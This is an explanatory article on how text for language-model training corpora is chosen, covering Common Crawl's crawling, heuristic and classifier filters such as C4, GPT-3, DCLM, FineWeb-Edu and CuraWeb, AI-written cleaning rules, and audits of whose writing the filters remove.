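# Who decides what AI models read: inclusion criteria and accountability for training corpora

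## What is a training corpus, and at what points are its texts chosen?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, the collection of texts its developers train it on. Current corpora contain trillions of tokens, and most of the text comes from the public web. Developers discard most of the text they could use, repeat some of the rest and have other models rewrite part of it. These decisions are collectively called curation.

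The training program takes a stretch of text from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The program compares those probabilities with the token that does follow in the text. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable next time. Over trillions of such adjustments, the model learns grammar, facts and styles of argument without anyone entering them by hand, because all of these help with prediction.

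### The stages of training

The companies behind the strongest models publish little about their corpora, so the best worked example is an open one, Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released this family of models with its training data in November 2025. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage.

Pretraining comes first and takes more than 90% of the computing power. It trains the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens that the developers picked to improve the model's mathematics, coding and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, train it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant,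 first by fine-tuning it on example answers, then by training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by rewarding good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

Post-training uses little text by comparison. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than 1% of the pretraining total. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same paper gives 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion of post-training, so the size of the middle stage varies a good deal between developers. The order of the stages is more consistent, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence for a model released almost a year after Olmo 3. The totals keep growing. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes an open model that was being trained on 18 trillion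 tokens in October 2026.

### Whether a crawler saves the page

Suppose a retired nurse describes on her own small website how a hospital ward ran in the 1970s. For a model to learn from her account, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves copies of pages) has to visit the site. Some large companies run their own crawlers, but most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit with about 18 staff that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found filtered versions of the archive in the training data of at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023.

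Each Common Crawl release is a sample of the web. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, a host being roughly one website, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The crawler chooses pages mainly by a measure called harmonic centrality. Every other site that links directly to a site adds 1 to its score, a site two links away adds a half, a site three links away adds a third, and so on. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer about the procedure. A high score makes a site more likely to enter the crawl and increases the number of its pages that the crawler fetches. A personal site with few inbound links scores poorly, however good its writing. The crawler also gives extra priority to addresses it hasn't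 visited lately.

A rule about links still selects texts, although Common Crawl does not consider this curation. Apart from fighting spam, it leaves judgements about content to its users; the director told Baack that such choices belong "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) of the Common Crawl Foundation compared how fully one 2024 crawl covered each of 5.7 million hosts with the share of the host's pages that a widely used quality filter would keep. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). Ostendorff estimates that the crawl missed some 58 million pages that the filter would have kept, assuming that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones. Many of these pages come from news publishers and scholarly repositories, and 23% come from addresses ending in .uk, which make up only 6%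 of hosts. In a simulation, hosts chosen by centrality covered 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 for hosts chosen at random.

Site owners can also keep pages out by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl obeys. Baack reports that the *New York Times* and Facebook block the crawler. English dominates the pages that remain, partly because the crawler works from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. The engineer rejected outright the common belief that the archive contains the whole web.

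### What happens to the saved page

The archive stores the nurse's page as code, with menus, notices and links around her text, so an extraction program has to find the prose. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures across the whole archive, of which only 58% had loaded successfully and yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. The choice of extraction program also affects how well the trained models perform. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DCLM, a testbed in which researchers compare training sets by training identical models on them. Models trained on the plain text that Common Crawl supplies scored 20.7 on a set of 22 benchmark tasks, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is a perfect score. Models trained on text from two stricter extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

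Heuristic filters then remove texts automatically using fixed rules. The Olmo 3 team blocks the addresses of known spam and pornography sites, then drops pages that are too short, too long or repetitive, have too many symbols, or contain stock spam phrases. A language detector removes everything that is not in English, so it would have removed the nurse's page if she had written it in Welsh.

When the team removes duplicates, it keeps whichever near-identical copy has the latest crawl date, so if a local newspaper reprinted the account, the team might keep the reprint and discard the original. The team also cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the collection, leaving at least one copy of each. This second step removed 14% of the text but very few whole documents.

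| Step in the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Documents from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After heuristic filters and language detection | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mixture | 3.15 billion |

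The last figure is about 1.2% of the first, but this overstates how selective the process is, because Common Crawl captures many pages repeatedly. About a third of the 9.7 billion documents that remain after deduplication reach the model.

That third is separated from the rest mainly by a quality classifier, a small model that scores each text by how similar it is to a reference set of texts somebody has labelled good. The team sorts the surviving pages into 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 tiers by score, making 480 bins.

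Developers filter for safety at different points in the sequence. The Olmo 3 team does part of this filtering for web pages at the start, with the list of blocked addresses. It also checks the academic PDFs, which make up 13.6% of the corpus, for private information, a step that removed 4.9% of the documents then remaining. Other developers search the text itself for forbidden words. Baack notes that Google dropped any page containing a term from a crowdsourced list of obscenities when it built C4, an influential corpus.

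### Weight, repetition and rewriting

If the nurse's account is kept through these steps, how often it appears in training still matters. Ettinger and colleagues set the proportions of topics and sources by experiment. They trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the text of a set of test tasks. They used the results to estimate how other mixtures would perform, then searched for the best one, limiting how often any source could repeat. The best mixture they found had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does.

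Within each topic, the quality score determines how often a page is repeated. In Ettinger and colleagues' example, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. Whole sources grow or shrink in the same way. Their pool held 137 billion tokens of computer code, which became 409 billion in the final mixture, so the model saw the average file about three times. Mathematical web pages grew from 34 to 152 billion tokens, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks shrank from 3.7 to 2.5 billion, or 0.04% of the total. Repeating a text helps less after a few passes, but a list of the documents in the corpus would still give a poor picture of what the model learned from.

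Developers change how much weight each source gets again during midtraining. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models had a midtraining stage of a trillion tokens. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of these tokens came from texts the models had already been trained on, with more weight on the sources that the developers rated higher.

Midtraining is also the stage at which other models rewrite the texts. The Olmo 3 team took discussions from academically minded forums on Reddit and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn them into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion tokens. The team also had Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages. About 58 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens come from datasets that the team labels synthetic, meaning that a model wrote the text. Rewriting a forum post this way keeps some of its content but little of the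 author's wording.

### Criterion, stand-in and reason

The DCLM project started with all of Common Crawl up to 2023, a pool of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Its final corpus keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the project's filters over a small random sample to see which steps remove the most text. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens. The full set of heuristic filters left 13%, and 2.1% remained after deduplication and quality scoring.

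Nobody reads all of the text that is kept, let alone what is discarded. At 250 words a minute, and three words to every four tokens, a person would need more than 20,000 years without sleep to read the 3.8 trillion tokens. The corpus for BERT, a 2018 Google model, consisted of English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The developers filtered neither because, as Held explains in *Data, Data, and Data*, they assumed that both were good. That choice could be described in one line, which was enough for a reader to agree or disagree with it. A modern pipeline applies a standard at every step, but few of those standards are stated.

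An inclusion criterion is the standard a text is supposed to meet, such as quality. A program cannot measure quality directly, so engineers choose a measurable stand-in, and they have some reason for preferring it to the alternatives. Keeping the criterion, the stand-in and the reason separate makes it easier to see what standard a step applies.

DCLM selects pages for quality, which it estimates by their similarity to two sets of examples: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. It keeps pages that score in the top 10%, so the nurse's memoir could be excellent and still score lower than a page that reads more like a helpful forum answer. DCLM uses this method because it improves benchmark performance. A model trained on pages chosen this way scored 41.0 on the 22 tasks, against 35.7 when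 Wikipedia served as the reference set. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of little help in picking training text. This is less surprising because "quality" doesn't have its ordinary meaning here. Ostendorff says it means a classifier's prediction of usefulness for pretraining, which is itself only a proxy for test scores. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, notes in a footnote that "quality filter" is not an accurate name for such filtering.

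The Olmo 3 check for private information is a rare case where the developers put their criterion in words: "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" They use this criterion because a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for strangers. To approximate it, they use labels that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 model assign after reading the opening of each document. An outsider can argue with the criterion, the reasoning or the labels much more easily than with a minimum page length or a centrality score, although those also keep some people's writing and drop other people's.

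The performance argument for filtering can also stop applying as models get larger and train for longer. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens, both unfiltered and with each of five filters applied separately. Small models did better with filtering, but models of 330 million parameters or more predicted text better when trained on the whole sample, given enough passes over it. By extrapolation, the full 240-trillion-token pool could overtake a filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a million times what the larger Olmo 3 model needed for pretraining, so the argument holds for now. Even a developer who dropped every filter would still be training on the pages that a crawler had fetched, in proportions that depend on which sites link to which.

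## How do filters and quality classifiers decide which pages stay?

Today's filters derive from a few corpora that developers built between 2019 and 2021. WebText, which OpenAI built to train its 2019 model GPT-2, used the simplest selection method. OpenAI collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how pretraining filters affect different websites, quotes this definition from the GPT-2 paper.

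WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2, used forum votes as a proxy for whether people had found a linked page worth their time. The votes were at least human judgements, but the voters were judging forum posts and didn't know they were choosing text to train a model. A good joke could pass as easily as a good essay. The votes continued to matter after GPT-2 because OpenAI later used WebText as an example of good writing.

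### C4's rules and its banned words

Later in 2019, Google tried written rules instead. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe building C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 text. They found that most of it was menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates rather than natural language. The table lists their main rules and some of the ordinary writing that each rule can also remove.

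| C4 rule | Target | What else it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only lines of three or more words that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Menus, error messages | Most verse, headings and lists |
| Drop pages with fewer than five sentences | Boilerplate | Short notices, captions |
| Drop lines containing the word "Javascript" | Warnings to switch it on | Sentences about the programming language |
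| Drop pages containing a curly bracket | Source code | Programming tutorials, some mathematics |
| Drop pages containing any word on a public list of obscenities | Offensive language | Medical pages, novels and news reports that use a listed word |
| Drop pages that a detector rates less than 99% likely to be English | Other languages | Pages that mix languages |

The team justified its banned-word list, the only rule that looks like a moral judgement, on the same practical grounds as its ban on code: such text was "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider". Those tasks were translation, summarisation, question answering and text classification, so the reason holds only for developers interested in the same tasks. Six years later, developers wanted models that could program, and the Olmo 3 team repeated its computer code three times over.

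C4's banned-word rule deletes a whole page if one listed word appears anywhere on it. It would delete a retired nurse's account of her ward if she quoted a patient using one of those words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published a version of C4 made without the rule, so researchers can check whose pages it removed.

### Repetition and stop words

Many later pipelines borrow their rules from Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind. These rules check surface features of the text. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, the average word length must be 3 to 10 characters, and at least 80% of the words must contain a letter. The page must also contain at least two of eight stop words, which are very common words that carry little meaning by themselves: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". English prose meets this condition within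 a sentence or two, but a table of part numbers may never meet it.

Other Gopher rules deal with repetition. A page fails if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if its most frequent pair of words makes up more than 20% of its characters, and the limits are lower for longer phrases. DeepMind's reason, which Mohri and colleagues quote, was that "excessive repetition is often linked with uninformative content". That is true of spam, but much verse also relies on repetition. Two of a villanelle's 19 lines each return three times, so 6 lines, or 32%, repeat an earlier one, and a page containing only a villanelle would fail.

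When Mohri and colleagues applied these rules separately to a random sample of Common Crawl, the repetition rules left 45.3% of the tokens and the stop-word rule left 50.4%. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models of 2023, uses both kinds of rule, along with a language filter and other similar rules. A reproduction of this full set of heuristic filters leaves 13%, as the previous section reported.

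People chose each of these thresholds, and other choices give a very different corpus. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-trillion-token corpus that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, built from twelve years of Common Crawl. With the traditional thresholds, the rules would have kept 12.7 billion of the team's 39.1 billion documents. The team judged that the rules were discarding too much good technical writing, because formulas contain few letters and many symbols. It lowered the required share of letters from 80% to 26%, halved the minimum length to 25 words and dropped five rules. The revised rules kept 34.2 billion documents.

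The team also exempted pages about mathematics, science and code from all the rules. This was a sensible fix, but it meant the team chose which subjects deserved an exemption. It did not exempt verse, which breaks the same rules for equally good reasons.

### GPT-3's classifier and its lottery

Such rules can remove gibberish, but they can't rank one readable page above another, so OpenAI trained a classifier to do that for GPT-3. Most current pipelines use some version of this method. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) explains the procedure in an appendix.

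The classifier learned to distinguish a reference set, made up of WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of online books, from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. It used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight according to how strongly it points to one set or the other, adds up the weights of the words on a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Word order does not affect the score. A high score means that a page's vocabulary resembles that of upvoted links, encyclopedia articles and books more than that of the average web page. The classifier does not test whether the page is true, well argued or original.

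The team didn't simply keep the pages above some score. For each page, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. In the programming library that the team used, the chance that such a draw exceeds a number x is (1 + x)^−α, where α (alpha) sets how quickly large draws become rare. Putting 1 − score in place of x gives the chance that a page survives:

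(2 − score)^−α

The team set α to 9. A page with a score of 0.9 therefore has about a 42% chance of being kept (1.1⁻⁹), while a page with a score of 0.1 has about a 0.3% chance (1.9⁻⁹).

*The Pile* (2021), which describes an early open corpus, reports a rebuilt version of this filter with α set to 3. The smaller number makes the lottery much kinder to low scorers:

| Classifier score | Chance of survival, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of survival, α = 3 (The Pile) |
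|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

OpenAI used a lottery because it wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that looked unlike the reference set, which allowed for the chance that the classifier might be wrong about them. It chose α = 9 to match the spread of scores that the classifier gave to WebText itself. The Pile's developers chose α = 3 because it left the amount of text they needed. In their tests, α = 3 kept 24% of Common Crawl and α = 9 kept 6%. A page could easily pass one developer's filter and fail the other's for reasons unrelated to any judgment of the page itself.

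Stricter settings don't always produce better models. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes an experiment with models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 40 gigabytes of text filtered at a different value of α. Mohri and colleagues report that the experiment found aggressive filtering can hurt performance. The suggested explanation was Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Selecting pages for their resemblance to WebText may make that resemblance a poor sign of quality, even if it is a fair one among ordinary pages.

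For GPT-3, the value judgement lies in the choice of reference set, which Brown and colleagues call "high-quality" without arguing for it. The same judgement also affected how often the model saw each source during training. It saw each token of WebText2, an enlarged WebText, 2.9 times on average, and each token of filtered Common Crawl 0.44 times. Reddit users, whom the paper thanks in its acknowledgements, had upvoted the WebText2 material, so their choices carried between six and seven times the weight of the filtered Common Crawl text.

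### What DCLM and FineWeb-Edu count as good

DCLM keeps the basic design but changes the training examples. Its classifier uses fastText, a fast and simple program for sorting texts. FastText assigns a list of numbers to each word or short phrase, averages these lists over the page, and uses the average to estimate how likely the page is to belong to the reference set.

Li and colleagues found that fastText did better than several more elaborate methods, including perplexity filtering, which keeps the pages that a small language model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers can easily predict. They also approximated GPT-3's reference set with Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books, but chose the instructions and forum explanations instead. The ideal text thus changed from an article or a book to a helpful reply. A company that wants to sell an assistant would naturally prefer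 such replies, but they are not obviously a better standard for good writing.

DCLM also doesn't keep any low-scoring pages at random. It keeps only the top 10%, so whether a page stays depends on how other pages score. The nurse's page could be dropped from the next corpus without having changed, because other people's pages had come to sound more like forum answers.

The AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, and derived an educational version, FineWeb-Edu, from it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) call their approach "primarily empirical" in *The FineWeb Datasets*. At each stage, they trained models on different versions of the data and compared the results. For FineWeb-Edu, they had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade nearly half a million pages from 0 to 5.

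Following the prompt, the model grades each page by adding points one at a time. A page gets the first point if it contains some basic information on an educational topic, and the fifth if it is outstandingly suited to teaching at primary or grade-school level. The developers aimed the prompt at school-level knowledge because the model otherwise favoured highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades, ran it over the whole of FineWeb and kept pages with a score of 3 or more. This removed more than 90% of a corpus that other filters had already cleaned, leaving about 1.3 trillion tokens.

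This criterion is at least written down, so readers can dispute it. They might ask why a page that suits a ten-year-old should count for more than one that suits an adult. The criterion also visibly affects the mix of subjects. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared 50 million documents from each corpus and found that science made up 19% of FineWeb-Edu and health 17.6%. FineWeb-Edu's three largest topics accounted for 48.2% of its documents, compared with 26.5% for CuraWeb's.

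### Nine grades for every page

Quality grading had become elaborate by 2026, as CuraWeb's pipeline shows. Its developers considered a single score too narrow, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade 500,000 documents on nine qualities: writing, coherence, completeness, logic, safety, knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning. They then trained a model of 300 million parameters to reproduce these grades, which made it practical to grade billions of documents.

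The filter removes any document that scores too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, however well it scores on the other grades. This step cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion, and removing duplicates reduced it to 6.4 billion.

The program grades each document from 0 to 3 on knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning, and adds these grades into what the team calls "content value". It drops documents with a total of 1 or less and samples the final corpus at random from the others, weighting each document 60% by content value and 40% by a diversity score. The diversity score favours documents unlike the rest of the collection.

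The instructions to GPT-4o state many of the value judgements outright. A text gets no points for practical helpfulness if it lacks "actionable guidance". It fails on safety if it involves serious issues "such as cheating, drugs, gambling, pornography, violence, horror", and passes if its main content is unrelated to these. Taken literally, the rule excludes ghost stories, war memoirs and advice for people who use drugs. GPT-4o may well have applied the rule less strictly, but the wording alone doesn't show whether it did.

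The nurse's account would probably score well for writing and knowledge but badly for practical helpfulness, because she describes a ward rather than explaining how to run one. The preference for practical material also shows in the mix of topics. Before the final draw, arts and entertainment was the largest topic, with 9.3% of the documents. Afterwards, health was the largest, and the shares of education, law and programming had all grown.

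The method works by the usual test of benchmark performance. The team trained models of 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each corpus and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. CuraWeb's model scored 48.1, DCLM's 46.3 and FineWeb-Edu's 44.3. The largest gain was on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, as one would expect from a method that favors knowledge and reasoning.

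### Rules that an AI system writes

Writing rules for each kind of text takes experts a lot of time. In *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) used a group of language models to do this work. Their system, DataEvolve, produces cleaning instructions that determine which pages stay and which sentences stay within them.

The team applied it to 672 billion tokens of academic web text, divided into eight categories by subject and quality. For each category the system went through 30 rounds of the same cycle:

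1. One model reads 100 sample documents and adds the faults it finds to a running list.
2. A second model writes cleaning instructions that address the list, starting from the best instructions so far.
3. A third model follows the instructions on 500 documents.
4. A fourth compares 50 of the results with the originals, grades each from 1 to 10 and comments on what to improve.

The instructions with the highest average grade then go to work on the whole category. The final corpus, Darwin-CC, has 504 billion tokens.

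Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.1 on 18 benchmarks after training on Darwin-CC, compared with 40.2 for the uncleaned text and 42.4 for DCLM. Mi and colleagues warn that the comparison with DCLM may not be entirely fair, because their corpus is all academic and DCLM is general. The comparison with the uncleaned text is sounder, as is a comparison with text cleaned using lower-graded instructions from the same system. Models trained on that text averaged only 41.2, so the repeated rounds did improve the rules.

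People still set the aim. The instructions to the first model define good training text as natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe, and explain "natural" as authentic human language that is diverse in style. Over 30 rounds, the system departed from that definition without needing a person's approval. Its final rules for one of the mathematics categories tell the cleaning model to remove slang, greetings, emojis and the author's asides, and to "maintain an academic, formal tone".

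The rules for high-quality medical text go further and require the cleaning model to either delete any claim that has no reference or add a hedge such as "may". The text in the corpus can therefore be more cautious than the original page. The rules also require removing author names and institutions.

Cleaning raised scores on MMLU from 27.5 to 46.1 but lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations are likely to continue, from 65.3 to 62.2. Scores on tests of social and physical common sense fell by less than a point. Mi and colleagues suspect that the rules had removed the colloquial language these tests depend on. The system couldn't have detected these declines, because its selection criterion is the fourth model's grade of another language model's editing, and nobody trains a new model on the cleaned pages until the rules are final.

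### Whether large models need a filter

All of these methods assume that models learn better from selected text. The 2026 experiments by Mohri and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, are the strongest challenge to that assumption so far. The team trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random Common Crawl samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens, then measured loss, which indicates how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

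On the smallest sample, models of about 330 million parameters or more did better with no filter than with any of the five, given enough training. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better without the looser filters. The lowest loss overall came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on all the data, unfiltered.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM tokens because the filter had originally left only about 14 million, which might have been too few for a fair comparison. Large enough models still did better on the unfiltered sample.

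Larger samples make it harder to do without a filter. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data needed roughly one pass over the 670-million-token sample to overtake one trained on data from the RefinedWeb filter, about three passes over 2 billion tokens and about ten over 10 billion. The team estimated that overtaking the filter on the full DCLM pool would take about 10³⁰ operations. It extended the trend in two ways, first by fixing the number of training tokens per parameter and then by fixing the number of passes. The team puts the largest current pretraining runs at around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less than its estimate, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. A projection so far beyond current runs deserves some caution, but the close agreement between the two methods is reassuring.

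In a further test, the team added pages whose words it had shuffled into random order. The small models did worse. The 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the real ones eight to one, and the team expected it to catch up even then. Shuffled text still carries some information, since a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". The team's explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to handle junk separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

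In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) found that a larger model gained more from filtering than a smaller one, the opposite of what Mohri and colleagues found. They continued training Meta's Llama 2 on Portuguese web text, giving one model 100 billion tokens and another two passes over the 10 billion tokens that a classifier had rated as educational or scientific. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the selected text scored 37.6 on a Portuguese benchmark and the other scored 34.6. At 1.1 billion parameters, the model trained on the selected text scored slightly lower, 13.7 to 14.4.

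The two results may still be compatible. The larger Portuguese corpus had already been cleaned and deduplicated, and the model trained on it saw each page only once, whereas unfiltered text tends to outperform filtered text after several passes. The studies also measured performance differently. Almeida and colleagues used a wide range of tasks, and their biggest gains were in general knowledge and exam questions, the kind of material that an educational filter selects. Mohri and colleagues mainly used loss, and they cite other work in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without improving loss on high-quality text.

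Loss also depends on the text that the model has to predict. Mohri and colleagues averaged it over three collections: C4, which was filtered with the banned-word list; FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered with the school-level grading; and Cosmopedia, which a language model wrote. This makes the result more impressive in one way, because the model trained on unfiltered text did better even on a test that favours filtering. But the experiment only tested how well models predict text that somebody has already approved. It doesn't show whether a model trained on unfiltered text is also better at predicting the writing that filters discard, though one would expect it to be.

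Nor did the team measure model values. Its own theory suggests why these might need separate treatment. Suppose that a fraction p of the relevant training examples give the right answer to some question, and that a filter keeps a fraction T of these and a fraction F of the examples that give a wrong answer. In the theory, filtering changes a large model's probability of answering correctly from p to

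pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The filter helps only if F is smaller than T, and can't help much if p is already close to 1. The team argues that p is high for factual questions. It used GPT-5 mini to check Common Crawl pages against exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one.

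Moral and political disputes have no agreed right answer, so T and F become the rates at which the filter keeps each side's pages. If opinion on the web is evenly divided and a filter keeps 10% of one side's pages and 5% of the other's, the formula gives a two-to-one split among the pages kept. The team measured loss and ran three benchmarks, covering school science, physical common sense and social common sense, but none of these measures was designed to detect such a shift.

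## Whose writing do the filters keep, and whose do they remove?

Filters can shift the balance between groups of people as well as between opinions, and researchers have measured such shifts for many groups. Some audits compare texts by different people, such as speakers of two dialects, and others compare texts about different people, whoever wrote them. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) draws this distinction, which matters because a filter can remove a group's own writing and keep what outsiders write about the group.

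### Wealth, education and place

The best-known audit, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), tested a reconstruction of GPT-3's quality classifier on school newspapers. The team collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools published online between 2010 and 2019. These articles belong to one genre but come from very different places, and the team could use each school's ZIP code to match it to census data. They rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using an open copy of WebText instead of the original. After training on 240 million words each of reference text and unfiltered Common Crawl, the classifier told the two apart 92% of the time.

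Newspapers from larger schools scored higher, as did those from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The team ran a regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. A school's average score rose by about one percentage point with each of the following:

- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees
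- a 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population

Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on money. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one school has 2,000 students in a wholly urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. Another has 250 students in a wholly rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 20% of adults have degrees. The regression predicts a gap of about 14 points between their scores. Under GPT-3's random selection, a page that scores 0.44 is a little over twice as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.30, so a modest gap in scores can lead to a large gap in how much of each school's writing enters the corpus.

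The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) stretches this result by citing it for the general claim that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText favour wealthy, educated, urban areas. The evidence covers only one rebuilt classifier and one genre of writing by teenagers.

*AboutMe*, a broader audit, gives a more mixed picture. It covers 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. The researchers ran one other page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the quality classifiers. But a country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP, and individuals' pages generally fared better than organisations', although organisations can afford editors. Gopher's rules, for example, removed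 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages.

The language detectors produced the clearest geographical gap. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed a looser test for English. Foreign names and product names can mislead a detector, and many Asian sites print the same text in two languages. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four detectors after the researchers controlled for subject and length.

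Some of the imbalance comes from crawling rather than text filters, since a crawler that follows links misses many sites. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* estimates that 51.3% of C4's pages sat on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03%. Many sites rent servers abroad, so these figures probably understate both countries' contributions.

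### Subject matter

A page's subject usually predicts its score better than anything about its writer. In the school newspapers, an opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Pieces twice as long scored 9 points higher, and pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

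Subject also determines which occupations the filters favour. *AboutMe* calculated the effect of removing the tenth of pages that scored lowest on a classifier with a reference set like GPT-3's. Home inspectors would lose 33% of their pages and estate agents 23%. If a developer kept only the top tenth, news correspondents would keep 38% of theirs. With Wikipedia alone as the reference set, the classifier gave high scores to sopranos and composers and low scores to people who called themselves "momma".

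These preferences follow from the reference sets. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the sites in the open copy of WebText supplied 75% of its documents, and that large British and American news outlets supplied the most. A classifier trained on such a collection will tend to score election coverage highly.

The team also checked the classifier against three human standards of quality. It scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the classifier's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' (0.12). The classifier's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than essays on the team's baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower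 than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than a collection of self-published novels.

### African American English

The most quoted figures on dialect come from the C4 audit. The researchers labelled each document with its most likely variety of English, using a program trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to census data. C4's banned-word list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned.

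Newer filters show the same tendency. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of them, including the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, on equal numbers of web documents in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave lower scores to the documents in African American Language. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had been trained on Wikipedia, which is written in formal English. The team also searched 12 corpora for African American Language. FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share, at 0.0009% of documents, compared with about 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb, the corpus it was filtered from.

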